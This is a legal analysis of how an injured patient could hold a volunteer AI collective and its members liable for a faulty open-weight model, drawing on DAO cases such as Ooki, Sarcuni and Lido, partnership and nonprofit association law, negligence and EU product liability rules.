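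The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. This made it illegal for Americans to use the listed smart contracts. Six users sued in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, arguing that Tornado Cash was software and not an entity the Treasury could sanction.

In August 2023, a federal trial court in Texas upheld the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash. The judge accepted that the founders, the developers and a DAO together formed an association with a common purpose, and that it had an interest in the smart contracts. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in November 2024. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest, but the appeal judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own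 them or exclude others from using them. They also rejected the Treasury's argument that the code counted as a contract or a service. They therefore did not have to decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, though federal prosecutors continued a separate criminal case against one of the developers.

Publishers cannot recall model weights after release either, but anyone who has a copy of a model can alter it, delete it or refuse to share it, which nobody could do with the smart contracts. More importantly, the Fifth Circuit was interpreting the word "property" in a sanctions statute. It did not hold that people escape liability for harm caused by software once they give up control of it. A patient who sues over a wrong dose does not need to show that the collective owns every copy of its model.

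The Ooki DAO case is a useful guide to what a claimant should ask a court to order. A collective usually still controls its repository, its hosting account and its future releases, much as Ooki DAO controlled its keys. A court could therefore realistically order it to publish a warning and a corrected version, but not to withdraw the model from circulation.

### The invented collective in court

Suppose that the patient sues the invented collective in California and that the group has always released its work under one project name. The table compares the group with Ooki DAO.

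| Requirement | Ooki DAO | Collective (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more people | Token holders | At least the three maintainers and twelve voting members |
| Mutual consent | Holders kept tokens that gave them votes | The fifteen took part in the group's decisions |
| Common lawful purpose | Governing a trading platform and its treasury | Building and releasing a text model |
| Common name | "Ooki DAO" | The project name on the repository and the host |
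| Fairness | The platform allegedly broke federal law | The patient alleges an injury caused by the model |
| Notice | Chat box, forum and two founders | A in person, plus the group's chat server and repository |

The invented group is arguably an easier case than Ooki DAO because its members chose to work together, whereas many of Ooki DAO's members had perhaps only bought a token. The patient also doesn't have to decide whether the twenty-five occasional contributors were members, because two people are enough to form an association. In a permissionless training run, by contrast, someone who lends a computer in exchange for tokens may be closer to a supplier than a member.

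Jurisdiction would be harder to establish than it was for the CFTC. The patient's claims arise under state law, so the lawyers would have to link the group's conduct to California, not just to the United States as a whole. It would help if A lived and worked on the release there. If the only link was that a Californian firm had downloaded a free file, the group could argue that it had never aimed its work at the state. The patient would probably have to use a state court in any case, because federal courts normally hear state-law claims only between citizens of different states. An association counts as a citizen of every state where it has a member, and nobody knows where B and C live.

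If the court has jurisdiction and the group doesn't respond to the suit, the patient could prove the amount of the damage and obtain a default judgment for the full $1.5 million. Under California law, a judgment against an association is enforceable only against the association's property, and the patient would need separate grounds to make members pay. That leaves the $180,000 in donations, which is in B's account. The patient would have to show that B holds the money for the group and then obtain an order against B or the payment company. The judgment may be worth nothing if B moves the money first.

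In England, the patient would sue A by name, add B and C once a court order revealed their identities, and perhaps ask the court to let A represent the other voting members. A could object that members who only voted had different defences from the person who helped run the project.

### Where the claim breaks down

A claimant may be unable to show a common purpose. People who fine-tune the same base model and upload their own versions may never have dealt with one another, and using the same file does not make them an association. The DeFi Education Fund's objection is much stronger when a claimant tries to sue them as one defendant. The claimant would instead have to sue whoever published the harmful version. Early EleutherAI is a less clear case. Anyone who said they belonged counted as a member, but its core volunteers plainly worked on shared projects under a shared name.

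Notice can fail if the group is inactive. In *Asiacell v. Doe* (2018) and *LawRank v. LawRankSEO.com* (2021), both cited by the DeFi Education Fund, federal courts in California refused to allow service by email or Facebook when the claimant had no evidence that the defendant used the account. Notice posted in an abandoned repository could fail for the same reason. Before serving the papers, the claimant should save evidence of recent activity, such as replies from maintainers or a new release, and look for at least one member to serve in person.

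Many collectives have no assets worth pursuing. Donors often pay for computing power directly, so a group can train an expensive model without holding much money. A token treasury may hold more, but to reach it, the court needs power over someone who can move the tokens. The claimant should identify that person before paying for a lawsuit, and ask early for an order freezing the funds.

Finally, the court may have no one it can force to obey the order. A judge can fine or jail a person who defies an injunction only if the court can identify and reach that person. In the invented example, A can publish a correction, so an order that binds the group and names A could work. If A had left the project and given up access before the lawsuit, the order would depend on B and C, who could ignore it while they stayed anonymous. The patient could still ask the host to take down the official copy, but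 this would not fix the version inside the firm's app.

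## Making members pay personally

If the patient collects the hypothetical collective's $180,000, $1.32 million remains unpaid, and the patient needs a legal reason to make particular members pay it. A member whose own carelessness caused the harm is liable in any kind of group. Members who did nothing wrong may also owe the group's debt, which in most legal systems depends largely on whether the group runs a business for profit.

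### The partnership test

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership. Most American states have nearly the same rule, and England's is similar. The test depends on the facts of each case, so a court may not settle the matter until trial.

The usual dispute is over whether the members are co-owners. Judges consider whether they can take part in managing the business, whether they share its profits and losses, and whether they have contributed money, property or work. The right to take part in management matters most. Anyone who receives a share of the profits is also presumed to be a partner, unless the money is payment for something else, such as wages, rent or loan interest.

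Partners are jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts, including compensation for harm that one of them causes in the course of the business. But a judgment against a partnership is not automatically a judgment against each partner. In California, a claimant who wants to collect from the partners' own property must also sue them by name, and must normally try to collect from the partnership's property first.

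### Sarcuni: every token holder a partner

Larry Burns, a federal judge in San Diego, was apparently the first to apply this test to a DAO. The case, *Sarcuni et al v. bZx DAO et al* (Burns, 2023), concerned the group that later became Ooki DAO. In November 2021, one of its developers opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email. Software hidden in the document let a hacker find the private key to funds on two of the three blockchains the platform used and take about $55 million. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but users alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years.

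Nineteen users, who had lost $1.7 million between them, sued for negligence. They named the DAO, Bean and Kistner, two of the founders' companies and two investors, arguing that all of them were partners. Their suit is closer to the patient's claim than the CFTC's case was, because the users wanted compensation for a careless mistake.

The defendants did not seriously dispute that the DAO was an association running a business for profit. They argued that token holders had too little control to be co-owners and had never agreed to share profits or losses. Burns found the users' allegations sufficient on both points. Token holders could propose and vote on hiring people, changing the DAO's goals and distributing its treasury among themselves. Someone who controls only part of a business can still be a partner in it. He treated the power to vote for a payout as evidence of profit sharing, and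 noted that agreeing to share profits normally implies agreeing to share losses.

The defendants warned that this would be a "radical expansion" of partnership law and would expose every token holder to unlimited liability. Burns was unsympathetic because, as the CFTC had also pointed out, the people behind the DAO had chosen not to register an entity with limited liability.

The judge accepted that anyone who held the token was a partner, with some odd results. Two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, stayed in the case because they had allegedly taken part in decisions, which only token holders could do. Leveragebox, the founders' company that allegedly ran the trading service at the time of the hack, was dismissed because the users had not alleged that it held tokens, helped manage the DAO or shared its profits. An investor could therefore owe the entire loss as a partner, but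 to recover from the company running the service, the users would have to prove that it had itself been negligent.

Bean also left the case because the court lacked jurisdiction over him, even though Burns found enough to treat him as a partner. A claimant trying to collect from members in several countries may face the same problem with each one.

### Lido: only those who help run the business

Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, considered a narrower theory in *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* (Chhabria, 2024). Lido DAO runs a staking service that pools its users' cryptocurrency and locks it up as collateral so that selected operators can help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. The users get 90% of the rewards, Lido gets 5%, and the operators get the other 5%. According to the complaint, Lido had more than $30 billion staked at once, which would bring it about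 $50 million a year.

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO, Lido's governance token, in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued the DAO and four investment firms because nobody had registered the tokens as securities. He conceded that the firms had not broken the securities statute directly, so his case against them depended on whether they were partners in Lido.

The DAO did not respond. A company called Dolphin CL appeared in its place and argued that Lido was only software that anyone could copy and run. Chhabria replied that Samuels was suing the people who ran this particular service, and he pointed to the votes, the treasury and the more than 70 employees. An AI collective could expect a similar answer if it argued that its model was just a file anyone could download.

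The investors' better argument was that Lido did not work like a partnership. A partnership normally admits a new partner only if all the others agree, and it buys out a partner who leaves, whereas anyone could buy or sell LDO on an exchange. But partners can change these rules by agreement, even an unspoken one, and Chhabria thought it reasonable to infer that the founders had done so when they designed the token. It also did not matter that Lido had not yet paid any profits to token holders. Profit sharing is evidence of a partnership in California but not a requirement, and Samuels alleged that the founders planned to distribute the revenue eventually.

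Samuels argued that only token holders who could participate meaningfully in running the business were partners, and Chhabria applied that standard to each firm.

| Investor | Alleged purchase | Alleged role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million tokens, a tenth of the supply | Guided Lido's development, contributed research and code | Stayed in the case |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million of tokens | Announced that it would take part in governance, gave an opinion on Lido's priorities | Stayed in the case |
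| Dragonfly | $25 million of tokens, then more | Voted to sell itself more tokens, said it looked forward to being more active | Stayed in the case, as "a closer call" |
| Robot Ventures | Unknown part of a 30-million-token sale | None beyond the purchase | Dismissed |

Lido had called Robot Ventures a strategic partner and praised its expertise, and one of the firm's founders had praised Lido. Samuels argued from this that the firm must have had much the same role as the others. Chhabria accepted that this might be true but noted that Samuels had not alleged that the firm had done or said anything about governance. He said Samuels could ask to add the firm again if evidence emerged that it had played an active role.

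Leveragebox and Robot Ventures had the least trouble getting out of these lawsuits, and their cases show how much the theories differ. Under the *Sarcuni* theory, Robot Ventures would have been a partner because it held tokens. Under the *Lido* theory, a developer with few tokens but great influence might be a partner, while a small holder who occasionally voted might not. Most AI collectives have no token, so a judge would probably find the *Lido* approach easier to apply to them.

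The Lido case was still at an early stage at its last reported ruling, in September 2025. The court held that the defendants had waived any right to arbitration, a private alternative to court, by waiting too long to ask for it. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that a federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion the next month in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy*, another case against a DAO's investors. No court appears to have decided yet whether Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly were Lido's partners.

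### Does partnership law catch too many people?

In the Lido DAO ruling, Chhabria had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true, and he left open whether the partnership included only the founders, the large investors or every voter. Qureshi's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions* therefore goes too far in taking the ruling to suggest that any DAO member who participates in governance is liable. One observer told DL News that the decision merely let the case proceed and set no precedent.

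This is correct but not very comforting for a defendant. *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that many defendants settle after losing at this stage because the next one, the exchange of evidence, is expensive. A volunteer programmer would feel pressure to settle much sooner than a large investment firm would.

The firm mainly objects that Chhabria seemed willing to treat investors as partners if they merely intended to take an active role, an intention a defendant can hardly disprove before producing any evidence. His order does contain language to that effect. However, each of the three firms that stayed in the case had allegedly acted as well, though the only specific act alleged against Andreessen Horowitz was giving one opinion. A person who writes in a collective's chat that they would love to help steer the next release, but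 has not yet done so, probably faces less risk than the firm suggests.

Zetzsche, Buckley and Arner argued in *The Distributed Liability of Distributed Ledgers* (2018) that spreading control of a system among many parties may spread the liability among them too. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, Goldman doubts that there is a clear way to separate the partners from the other voters if every token carries a vote. He also worries that someone who buys a token later could take on potentially limitless liability for earlier events.

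His first concern is justified, because judges could interpret "meaningful participation" very differently. His second is less serious because, as Chhabria mentions in a footnote, California law may protect partners from personal liability for acts that took place before they joined. They could still lose whatever they had put into the partnership.

It is unclear how this protection would apply to an AI model. Suppose a collective releases a faulty model in March, someone joins the group in April, and the model injures a patient in May. The new partner would argue that the group incurred the liability when it published the fault in March, before they joined. The patient would answer that there was no liability until the injury, and that the group had kept the model online in the meantime. A partner who leaves the group remains liable for debts the partnership has already incurred.

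### When the group is not a business

Most volunteer collectives give their models away, and their members do not expect a share of any profit. A group is a partnership only if it runs a business for profit, however closely its members work together.

The traditional common-law view is that joining a club does not mean agreeing to pay its debts. In *Wise v Perpetual Trustee* (1903), the trustees of a club had taken on a lease and wanted the members to reimburse them. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies, held that club members ordinarily owe no more than their subscriptions. American courts also refused to impose liability for membership alone, but they did hold members liable for acts they had authorised, taken part in or later ratified. Since the association was not a legal person, courts could treat the members who approved a contract as having made it themselves.

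This exception could cause problems for a collective that votes on everything. A member who votes to release a model has not voted to give anyone the wrong dose of medicine, so a court would have to decide how closely the release was connected to the harm. Ratification would be easier to prove if the maintainers reported that the model was making dangerous errors and the members then voted to leave it online without a warning. That later vote would be much stronger evidence against them than the original one.

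Statutes have narrowed the exception. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for American states to adopt, published an act on unincorporated nonprofit associations in 1996 and a revised version in 2008. Under both, people do not owe the association's debts merely because they belong to it or help manage it, but they remain liable for their own wrongful conduct. Only a minority of states have adopted either act, and in a state with no similar statute, the older rule on authorising and ratifying still matters.

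California's own statute leads to much the same result for injuries. A member of a nonprofit association is liable if their own wrongful conduct caused the harm, or if they agreed in writing to accept liability. A judge can also disregard the association if a member has used it as a front, for instance by treating its money as their own. B should therefore keep the group's donations separate from personal savings.

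German law similarly distinguishes groups that exist to run a business from those that do not. Under section 54 of the German Civil Code, in force in its current form since 2024, most of the rules for registered associations also apply to unregistered ones with a non-commercial purpose, so their members do not normally owe the association's debts. If an unregistered association exists to run a business and has no state authorisation, partnership rules apply and its members are personally liable.

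Section 54 also makes anyone who enters into a transaction in an unregistered association's name personally liable for it. If several people do so together, each is liable for the whole sum. If A rents GPUs in the invented collective's name and the group cannot pay the $50,000 bill, the cloud company could collect the money from A, even if the whole group had approved the rental. The rule does not help the patient, who never had a transaction with the collective. The patient would have to show that A, B or C had personally committed a wrong. If an association registers, as LAION did, it can contract in its own name, so the people who sign on its behalf avoid this risk.

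### What each member of the invented collective owes

Suppose that a California court holds the invented collective liable for all the damage and that the patient has already collected the donations. If the fifteen people who govern the group are partners, each of them owes the patient the remaining $1.32 million. Between themselves, equal contribution would bring each person's share to:

$1,320,000 ÷ 15 = $88,000.

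The patient will probably start with A, the only maintainer with a known name. If A manages to pay the full amount, A can try to recover $88,000 from each of the other fourteen, or $1,232,000 in total, but A bears the risk that they are bankrupt or impossible to find. If only A and four others can pay, each of the five will end up paying $264,000. A rule in the group's charter that members are not liable would not bind the patient, who never agreed to it.

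The result also depends on who counts as a partner. A court might decide that only the maintainers were partners because the twelve voting members had too little influence. If the group had instead given all forty people tokens with a vote and a claim on its profits, a court following *Sarcuni* might treat them all as partners.

| Finding (invented example) | People liable as members | Most the patient can demand from each | Equal share after contribution |
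|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership of the maintainers | 3 | $1.32 million | $440,000 |
| Partnership of everyone who governs | 15 | $1.32 million | $88,000 |
| Partnership of everyone, through tokens | 40 | $1.32 million | $33,000 |
| Nonprofit association | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

A larger partnership reduces each member's eventual share of the loss but also gives the patient more people to pursue for the whole amount. The shares may not be equal, because partners normally divide losses in the same proportions as profits. A member entitled to 30% of the profits would owe $396,000 after contribution.

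If the collective were a nonprofit association, the patient could recover the $1.32 million only from people who had themselves committed a wrong. B chose the data and C uploaded the model, so the patient could at least investigate whether either had been careless. A voting member who knew nothing about any defect would be much less likely to be liable.

### What could turn volunteers into partners

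The hypothetical collective described at the start looks like a nonprofit association because it publishes its model for free, is funded by donations and gives nobody a share of its income. Paying an employee or reimbursing a volunteer for cloud bills would not change this.

Charging for access would not necessarily end the collective's nonprofit status. Suppose it charges companies to use a hosted copy of the model and makes a surplus of $100,000 a year. A California nonprofit association may run a business and spend the profits on its own purposes, so the collective could put the money into its next training run. If the fifteen people who govern it divided the surplus instead, each would receive about $6,667. They would then look very much like co-owners of a business, and each could face a claim for $1.32 million.

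A revenue share is harder to classify. California's presumption of partnership applies to a share of profits after expenses, and a share of gross revenue does not by itself establish a partnership. A freelancer who cleans data for 2% of sales is therefore probably still a supplier, particularly if the freelancer has no vote. A maintainer who receives a share of the profits each year and helps set prices has a much weaker case for not being a partner.

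When contributors are rewarded with tokens, it matters what the tokens entitle them to. Someone who lends a GPU for a fixed number of tokens per hour is selling a service, even if the tokens later rise in value. This changes if the tokens also carry votes and a claim on the treasury. In *Lido*, an alleged plan to distribute revenue in the future was enough to let the claim proceed, so a collective that promises token holders a share of later fees may face this risk before it has earned anything.

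Bittensor's miners seem closer to suppliers than to co-owners, at least while its token carries no on-chain vote. A subnet owner, who designs the task and receives a fixed percentage of the new tokens, looks more like someone running a business. But a claimant would still need to identify at least one co-owner and show that they ran the business together.

### Voting to defy a court

A vote can create a personal risk for members whether or not the group is a partnership. In April 2026, attackers took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project. Arbitrum DAO, which governs a network built on Ethereum, later controlled about $70 million of frozen ether. People with unpaid court judgments against North Korea claimed the frozen money because of the attack's suspected links to North Korean hackers.

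Their lawyers, Charles Gerstein and Jason Harrow, signed a restraining notice dated 30 April, warning that disobeying it was punishable as contempt of court. The text appears in the DAO's forum under the proposal to release the money, *[Constitutional] AIP*. The members still voted to release the money to a recovery fund, with about 91% in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* raised the possibility that participants had exposed themselves to legal risk.

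Members who carry out a decision to move money are in more danger than those who only vote for it, because a vote alone doesn't transfer anything. In the invented example, B would be most exposed because B controls the donation account. But an American injunction also binds people who know about it and actively help a party disobey it. If a court froze the $180,000 and the members voted to send it elsewhere, those who voted for the transfer could be fined personally.

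## Proving negligence or a defective product

If the hypothetical collective is a nonprofit association, the $1.32 million that its donations cannot cover must come from someone who was personally at fault or from the firm that built the app. The patient can bring a negligence claim against a person whose carelessness caused the harm, or a product liability claim against a business that supplied a defective product. A product liability claim does not require proof that anyone was careless.

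In a negligence case, the patient must prove a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, a causal link, and damage of a kind the law compensates. Damage is easy to prove here because the patient suffered a bodily injury. American tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, generally does not compensate people when bad code only costs them money, as Musser explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025). A clinic that lost $50,000 of business because the same app kept crashing would have a much weaker claim than the patient.

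### Whether volunteers owe a duty to strangers

Under American law, people ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this duty already covers the open release of a model. In the paper's example, a developer publishes a model without adequately testing whether it encourages self-harm, and a teenager who downloads it gets hurt. The developer can be liable for negligence even without a commercial motive.

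A judge can still make an exception on policy grounds. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check that their customers hold a valid driving licence. No court appears to have decided whether people who give away model weights should get a similar exception.

The duty also depends on what each person did. A contributor who supplied a dose table full of errors created a risk of a wrong dose, while one who corrected the documentation did not. B, who chose the data, is a more obvious defendant than the contributor who supplied the table.

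In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, English courts came close to deciding what the developers of free software owe its users. Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented Bitcoin, controlled Tulip Trading. According to RPC's *Bitcoin developers may owe fiduciary duties* (2023), the company said a cyber-attack had cost it access to a large amount of bitcoin. It sued the developers who maintain the software to make them write a patch to recover the coins. It argued that they owed it fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty a trustee owes a beneficiary.

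The High Court dismissed the claim without a trial. One reason, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *More digital asset litigation*, was that the patch would have helped Tulip alone, so writing it could have conflicted with the loyalty the developers would owe to every other user. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 3 February 2023 and sent the case to trial. Lord Justice Birss thought it arguable that the developers' role included "a duty to act to introduce code" for an owner in Tulip's position. But White & Case point out that the appeal did not settle whether developers owe such duties.

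Lawyers quoted by the New Law Journal (2023) warned that a win for Tulip would make anyone who had ever contributed open-source code owe duties to all its users. In March 2024, the High Court found in a separate case that Wright was not Bitcoin's inventor. The Free & Open Source Defense Fund, which had raised money for the defence, announced that the claimant had discontinued the lawsuit as of 16 April, so the trial never took place. *Tulip* therefore shows only that such a claim is not hopeless.

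The patient's claim is easier than Tulip's in one respect, because the patient suffered a physical injury rather than a financial loss and complains about something the maintainers did rather than their failure to help. Even the High Court judge who dismissed Tulip's claim thought it conceivable that developers must take reasonable care not to harm users when they change the software. But a duty to repair, which Tulip wanted, would be less useful against an AI collective, because its corrections would not reach the copy inside the firm's app.

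### What a careful maintainer would have done

To prove a breach, the patient must show that a maintainer took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. American judges sometimes express this with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that the invented collective could have tested its model on a set of dosage questions for $3,000, and that fixing the errors this revealed would have cut the chance of an injury like the patient's from 3% to 2%. The test would then have been worth 1% × $1.5 million = $15,000, five times its cost. Nobody knows these probabilities in a real case, and juries usually just hear that they should ask what a reasonably careful person would have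 done.

The maintainers could reply that people use a general text model for thousands of purposes and that no volunteer group can test them all. Ramakrishnan accepts that misuse is much harder to foresee with a general model than with one built for a single task. The reply would be weak if the group had advertised the model for health questions or B had deliberately added medical texts. It would be weaker still if a tester had reported in the group's chat, a week before C uploaded the file, that the model was giving dangerous doses. A careful maintainer would have dealt with such a report before the release, since the group could not recall the model afterwards.

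Ramakrishnan proposes making a breach easier to prove by letting the jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when it clearly malfunctions. He distinguishes a chatbot that gives plainly inaccurate information from one that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Under this rule, a dose ten times the maximum might be enough to get the patient's case to a jury, but a dose at the edge of what doctors recommend would not. The proposal works less well for a downloaded model than for a chatbot its developer still runs, because somebody else may have changed the downloaded model before it malfunctioned.

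### Tracing the error

Open weights help with this problem because the patient's expert can test the original model without the collective's permission. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a modified model's base version so that investigators can check whether a harmful output comes from the original or from later changes.

In the invented example, the expert would need the official file, the firm's version of the model and the complete app. The expert would test all three with the patient's details and the same settings, repeating the test many times because a model's answers can vary between runs. If the official file gave a dangerous dose in 30 runs out of 100 and the firm's version did so in 31, the fault was probably there at release. If the firm's version gave dangerous doses but the official file never did, the firm's changes would be the more likely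 cause. If both versions of the model were correct and only the app failed, the error might be in a step such as converting pounds to kilograms.

The patient must show both that the original model made the error and that the maintainers' carelessness made a difference, for example that a dosage test would have revealed the fault and led them to fix it or hold back the release. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks this second point will often be so hard to prove that developers should be liable without proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a patient had received a prescription for twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens,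 this is enough to support a finding that the negligence caused it.

This reasoning would help the patient if the maintainers had skipped a test for this kind of error, but much less if the firm's changes explained the wrong dose equally well.

The maintainers would also blame the firm, which chose to use a general text model to calculate doses. Another person's later carelessness does not necessarily excuse an earlier defendant, particularly if it was foreseeable, so a jury could hold both responsible. But Ramakrishnan gives an example that favours the maintainers, in which a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. He thinks the original developer should not be liable unless it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. A volunteer group that has never heard of the firm is in an even better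 position than that developer.

Deliberate misuse is harder to assess. Some people in the AI industry think only those who build a particular application should be liable, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. Anyone with modest technical skill can fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards, so a maintainer can hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. But courts often limit liability for other people's crimes even when those crimes are foreseeable. They are more willing to impose a duty when the danger is extreme, as Florida's supreme court did in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which concerned the theft and criminal use of anthrax. An 8-billion-parameter text model is far less dangerous than anthrax, though a model that could design a pathogen would be closer to that level of danger.

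The wrongdoer may also be working inside the project. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) describes the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers and maintained by one unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin. From 2021, someone using the name JiaT75 earned Collin's trust with useful contributions while other pseudonymous accounts pressed him to give up control. Collin gave JiaT75 the power to change the code in January 2023, and JiaT75 added a hidden back door in February 2024. Another volunteer noticed it before it spread widely. If it had caused harm, a jury might have asked why Collin trusted someone whose identity he didn't know, but JiaT75's two years of good work would have been a fairly strong answer.

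### What an "as is" clause does

Free software normally comes "as is", with no promise that it works. PHUSE's *Liability with OS* quotes a standard disclaimer that also says contributors are not liable on any legal theory, including negligence. The invented firm would accept terms like these when it downloaded the model, so it would have trouble suing the collective for its lost profits. The patient did not agree to the licence, and a contract between other people generally cannot take away the patient's right to sue for an injury.

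The licence may, however, bind a person who runs the model on a private laptop. Many legal systems still restrict clauses that exclude or limit liability. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, though volunteers could argue that they were not acting in the course of a business. Some licences include an exception for such laws. One that LG reprints in a product manual does not limit liability for death or personal injury from negligence where the law forbids it.

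The disclaimer may still matter as evidence in the patient's case. A prominent warning against using the model for medical decisions would help the maintainers show that they took care and that the firm ignored the risk. The words "as is" at the bottom of a licence would help much less, because they do not mention any particular danger.

A licence can also require a business to protect the volunteers. Mitchell (2023), in *Unlimited Indemnity for Unpaid Developers?*, discusses such a proposal by the programmer James Bottomley, based on section 9 of the Apache licence. Under that section, a business that offers its customers a warranty must cover any liability this creates for the contributors. If the firm had guaranteed the accuracy of its doses and somebody sued A because of that guarantee, A could demand repayment from the firm. The section does not cover A's own carelessness, and an indemnity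 from a bankrupt firm is worth very little.

### The case against a special exemption

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that many people rely on charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine, when they assume that the law will not hold them responsible for something they gave away. In 1876, the highest court of Massachusetts held that a charitable hospital did not have to compensate a patient for careless treatment of a broken leg, and other states adopted similar rules. A federal appeals court rejected the doctrine in 1942 in *Georgetown College v. Hughes*, and most states later abolished it or cut it back. Judges came to think that the great good hospitals did was no reason to make an injured patient bear the loss, and Choi thinks the same is true of people who donate code or AI models.

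This is a good answer to the claim that open-source developers are already immune, but it does not settle whether a legislature should protect them. Choi favours some protection. *Tainted Source Code* compares donated code with donated food and blood, for which American lawmakers generally kept liability but required proof of negligence or gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). Choi would apply either gross negligence or a professional standard to open-source developers, with an exception for purely academic publications. He says the argument extends in principle to open weights. Under a gross negligence standard, B would probably not be liable for missing one misplaced decimal point in a huge dataset, but might be liable for ignoring three reports of dangerous doses.

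The comparison with food is imperfect because people usually eat donated food much as they receive it, whereas strangers may modify a model several times before it harms anyone. Those changes make causation harder to prove, but they should not excuse a fault that was in the original file.

David Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which releases open models, would give developers less protection. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), he argues that they should meet the same legal standards as everyone else, including on negligence. He would exempt only scientific research, under four conditions. The institution must be a nonprofit, and its main purpose must be research, not product development. Its licences must forbid commercial use and require people to share their own versions on the same terms. It must also restrict access to verified researchers at nonprofit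 institutions.

Almost no AI collective could use this exception, because a group that lets anyone download its model already fails the last condition. Atkinson also focuses mainly on copyright, privacy and the environment, so he says less than Choi about how much care an unpaid maintainer should take. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) criticise sorting AI into "open" and "closed", and their criticism applies to exemptions too. A group that publishes its data and test results makes a defect much easier to trace than one that publishes only the weights, yet a blanket exemption for open models would treat both groups alike.

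### Volunteers and defendants without money

The most serious objection to liability is that it will drive volunteers away. A company can raise its prices to pay for insurance, but a volunteer who gives a model away earns nothing from the people it helps. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that strict liability, which does not depend on fault, makes developers pay for all the harm they cause although they receive only part of the benefit. He prefers negligence because a careful developer is not liable and judges can dismiss weak claims early. These protections are less reassuring if a volunteer has to pay a lawyer $40,000 to get a weak claim dismissed.

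Bottomley suggests on his blog, Hansen Partnership, that the public used to see the no-warranty clause as protection for innocent volunteers but now sees it as a way for large technology companies to avoid responsibility. The change is understandable, but it would be unfair to judge an unpaid maintainer by how Meta behaves.

In the United States, the federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 already generally protects unpaid volunteers for a nonprofit organisation from liability for ordinary negligence in that work, but not for gross negligence or worse. It does not protect the organisation itself, which is roughly the reverse of charitable immunity. The organisation need not be incorporated, but it must have a public-benefit purpose, such as education or charity. It is unclear whether releasing a general text model would qualify. If it does, A, B and C may already have much of the protection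 that Choi proposes.

Ramakrishnan points out that negligence liability can encourage care even when a defendant could never pay the full damages. This addresses another objection, that suing volunteers achieves little because, as Choi acknowledges, the average contributor is unlikely to have insurance or enough assets to compensate a victim. Ramakrishnan's example involves a developer facing trillion-dollar losses, but the reasoning also applies to the invented collective. Suppose only its $180,000 is at risk and the $3,000 dosage test would cut the chance of an injury from 3% to 2%.

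| Rule (invented figures) | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 3% × $180,000 = $5,400 | $3,000 + 2% × $180,000 = $6,600 |
| Negligence | 3% × $180,000 = $5,400 | $3,000 |

Under strict liability, the group saves $1,200 by skipping the test, even though the test would prevent $15,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, it saves $2,400 by running the test, because it is then not liable if an injury still occurs. This assumes that a court would reliably recognise reasonable care and that the group expects to be found. A pseudonymous maintainer who expects never to be found has no financial reason to run the test under either rule.

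### Product liability in the United States and the EU

American product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. Ramakrishnan thinks it "almost certainly" does not cover an open release with no commercial motive, though it might cover a company that gives away a model to help sell something else. The law is also unclear on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida treated a chatbot as one, but the parties later settled. The patient could try a product liability claim against the firm, but it would have little chance against the collective.

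European Union law is clearer. The Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the injury. The patient does not have to prove carelessness.

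The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a judge can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the firm refuses. If the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely, but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the judge can presume that too. The firm therefore gains little by arguing that nobody can explain how the model reached its answer.

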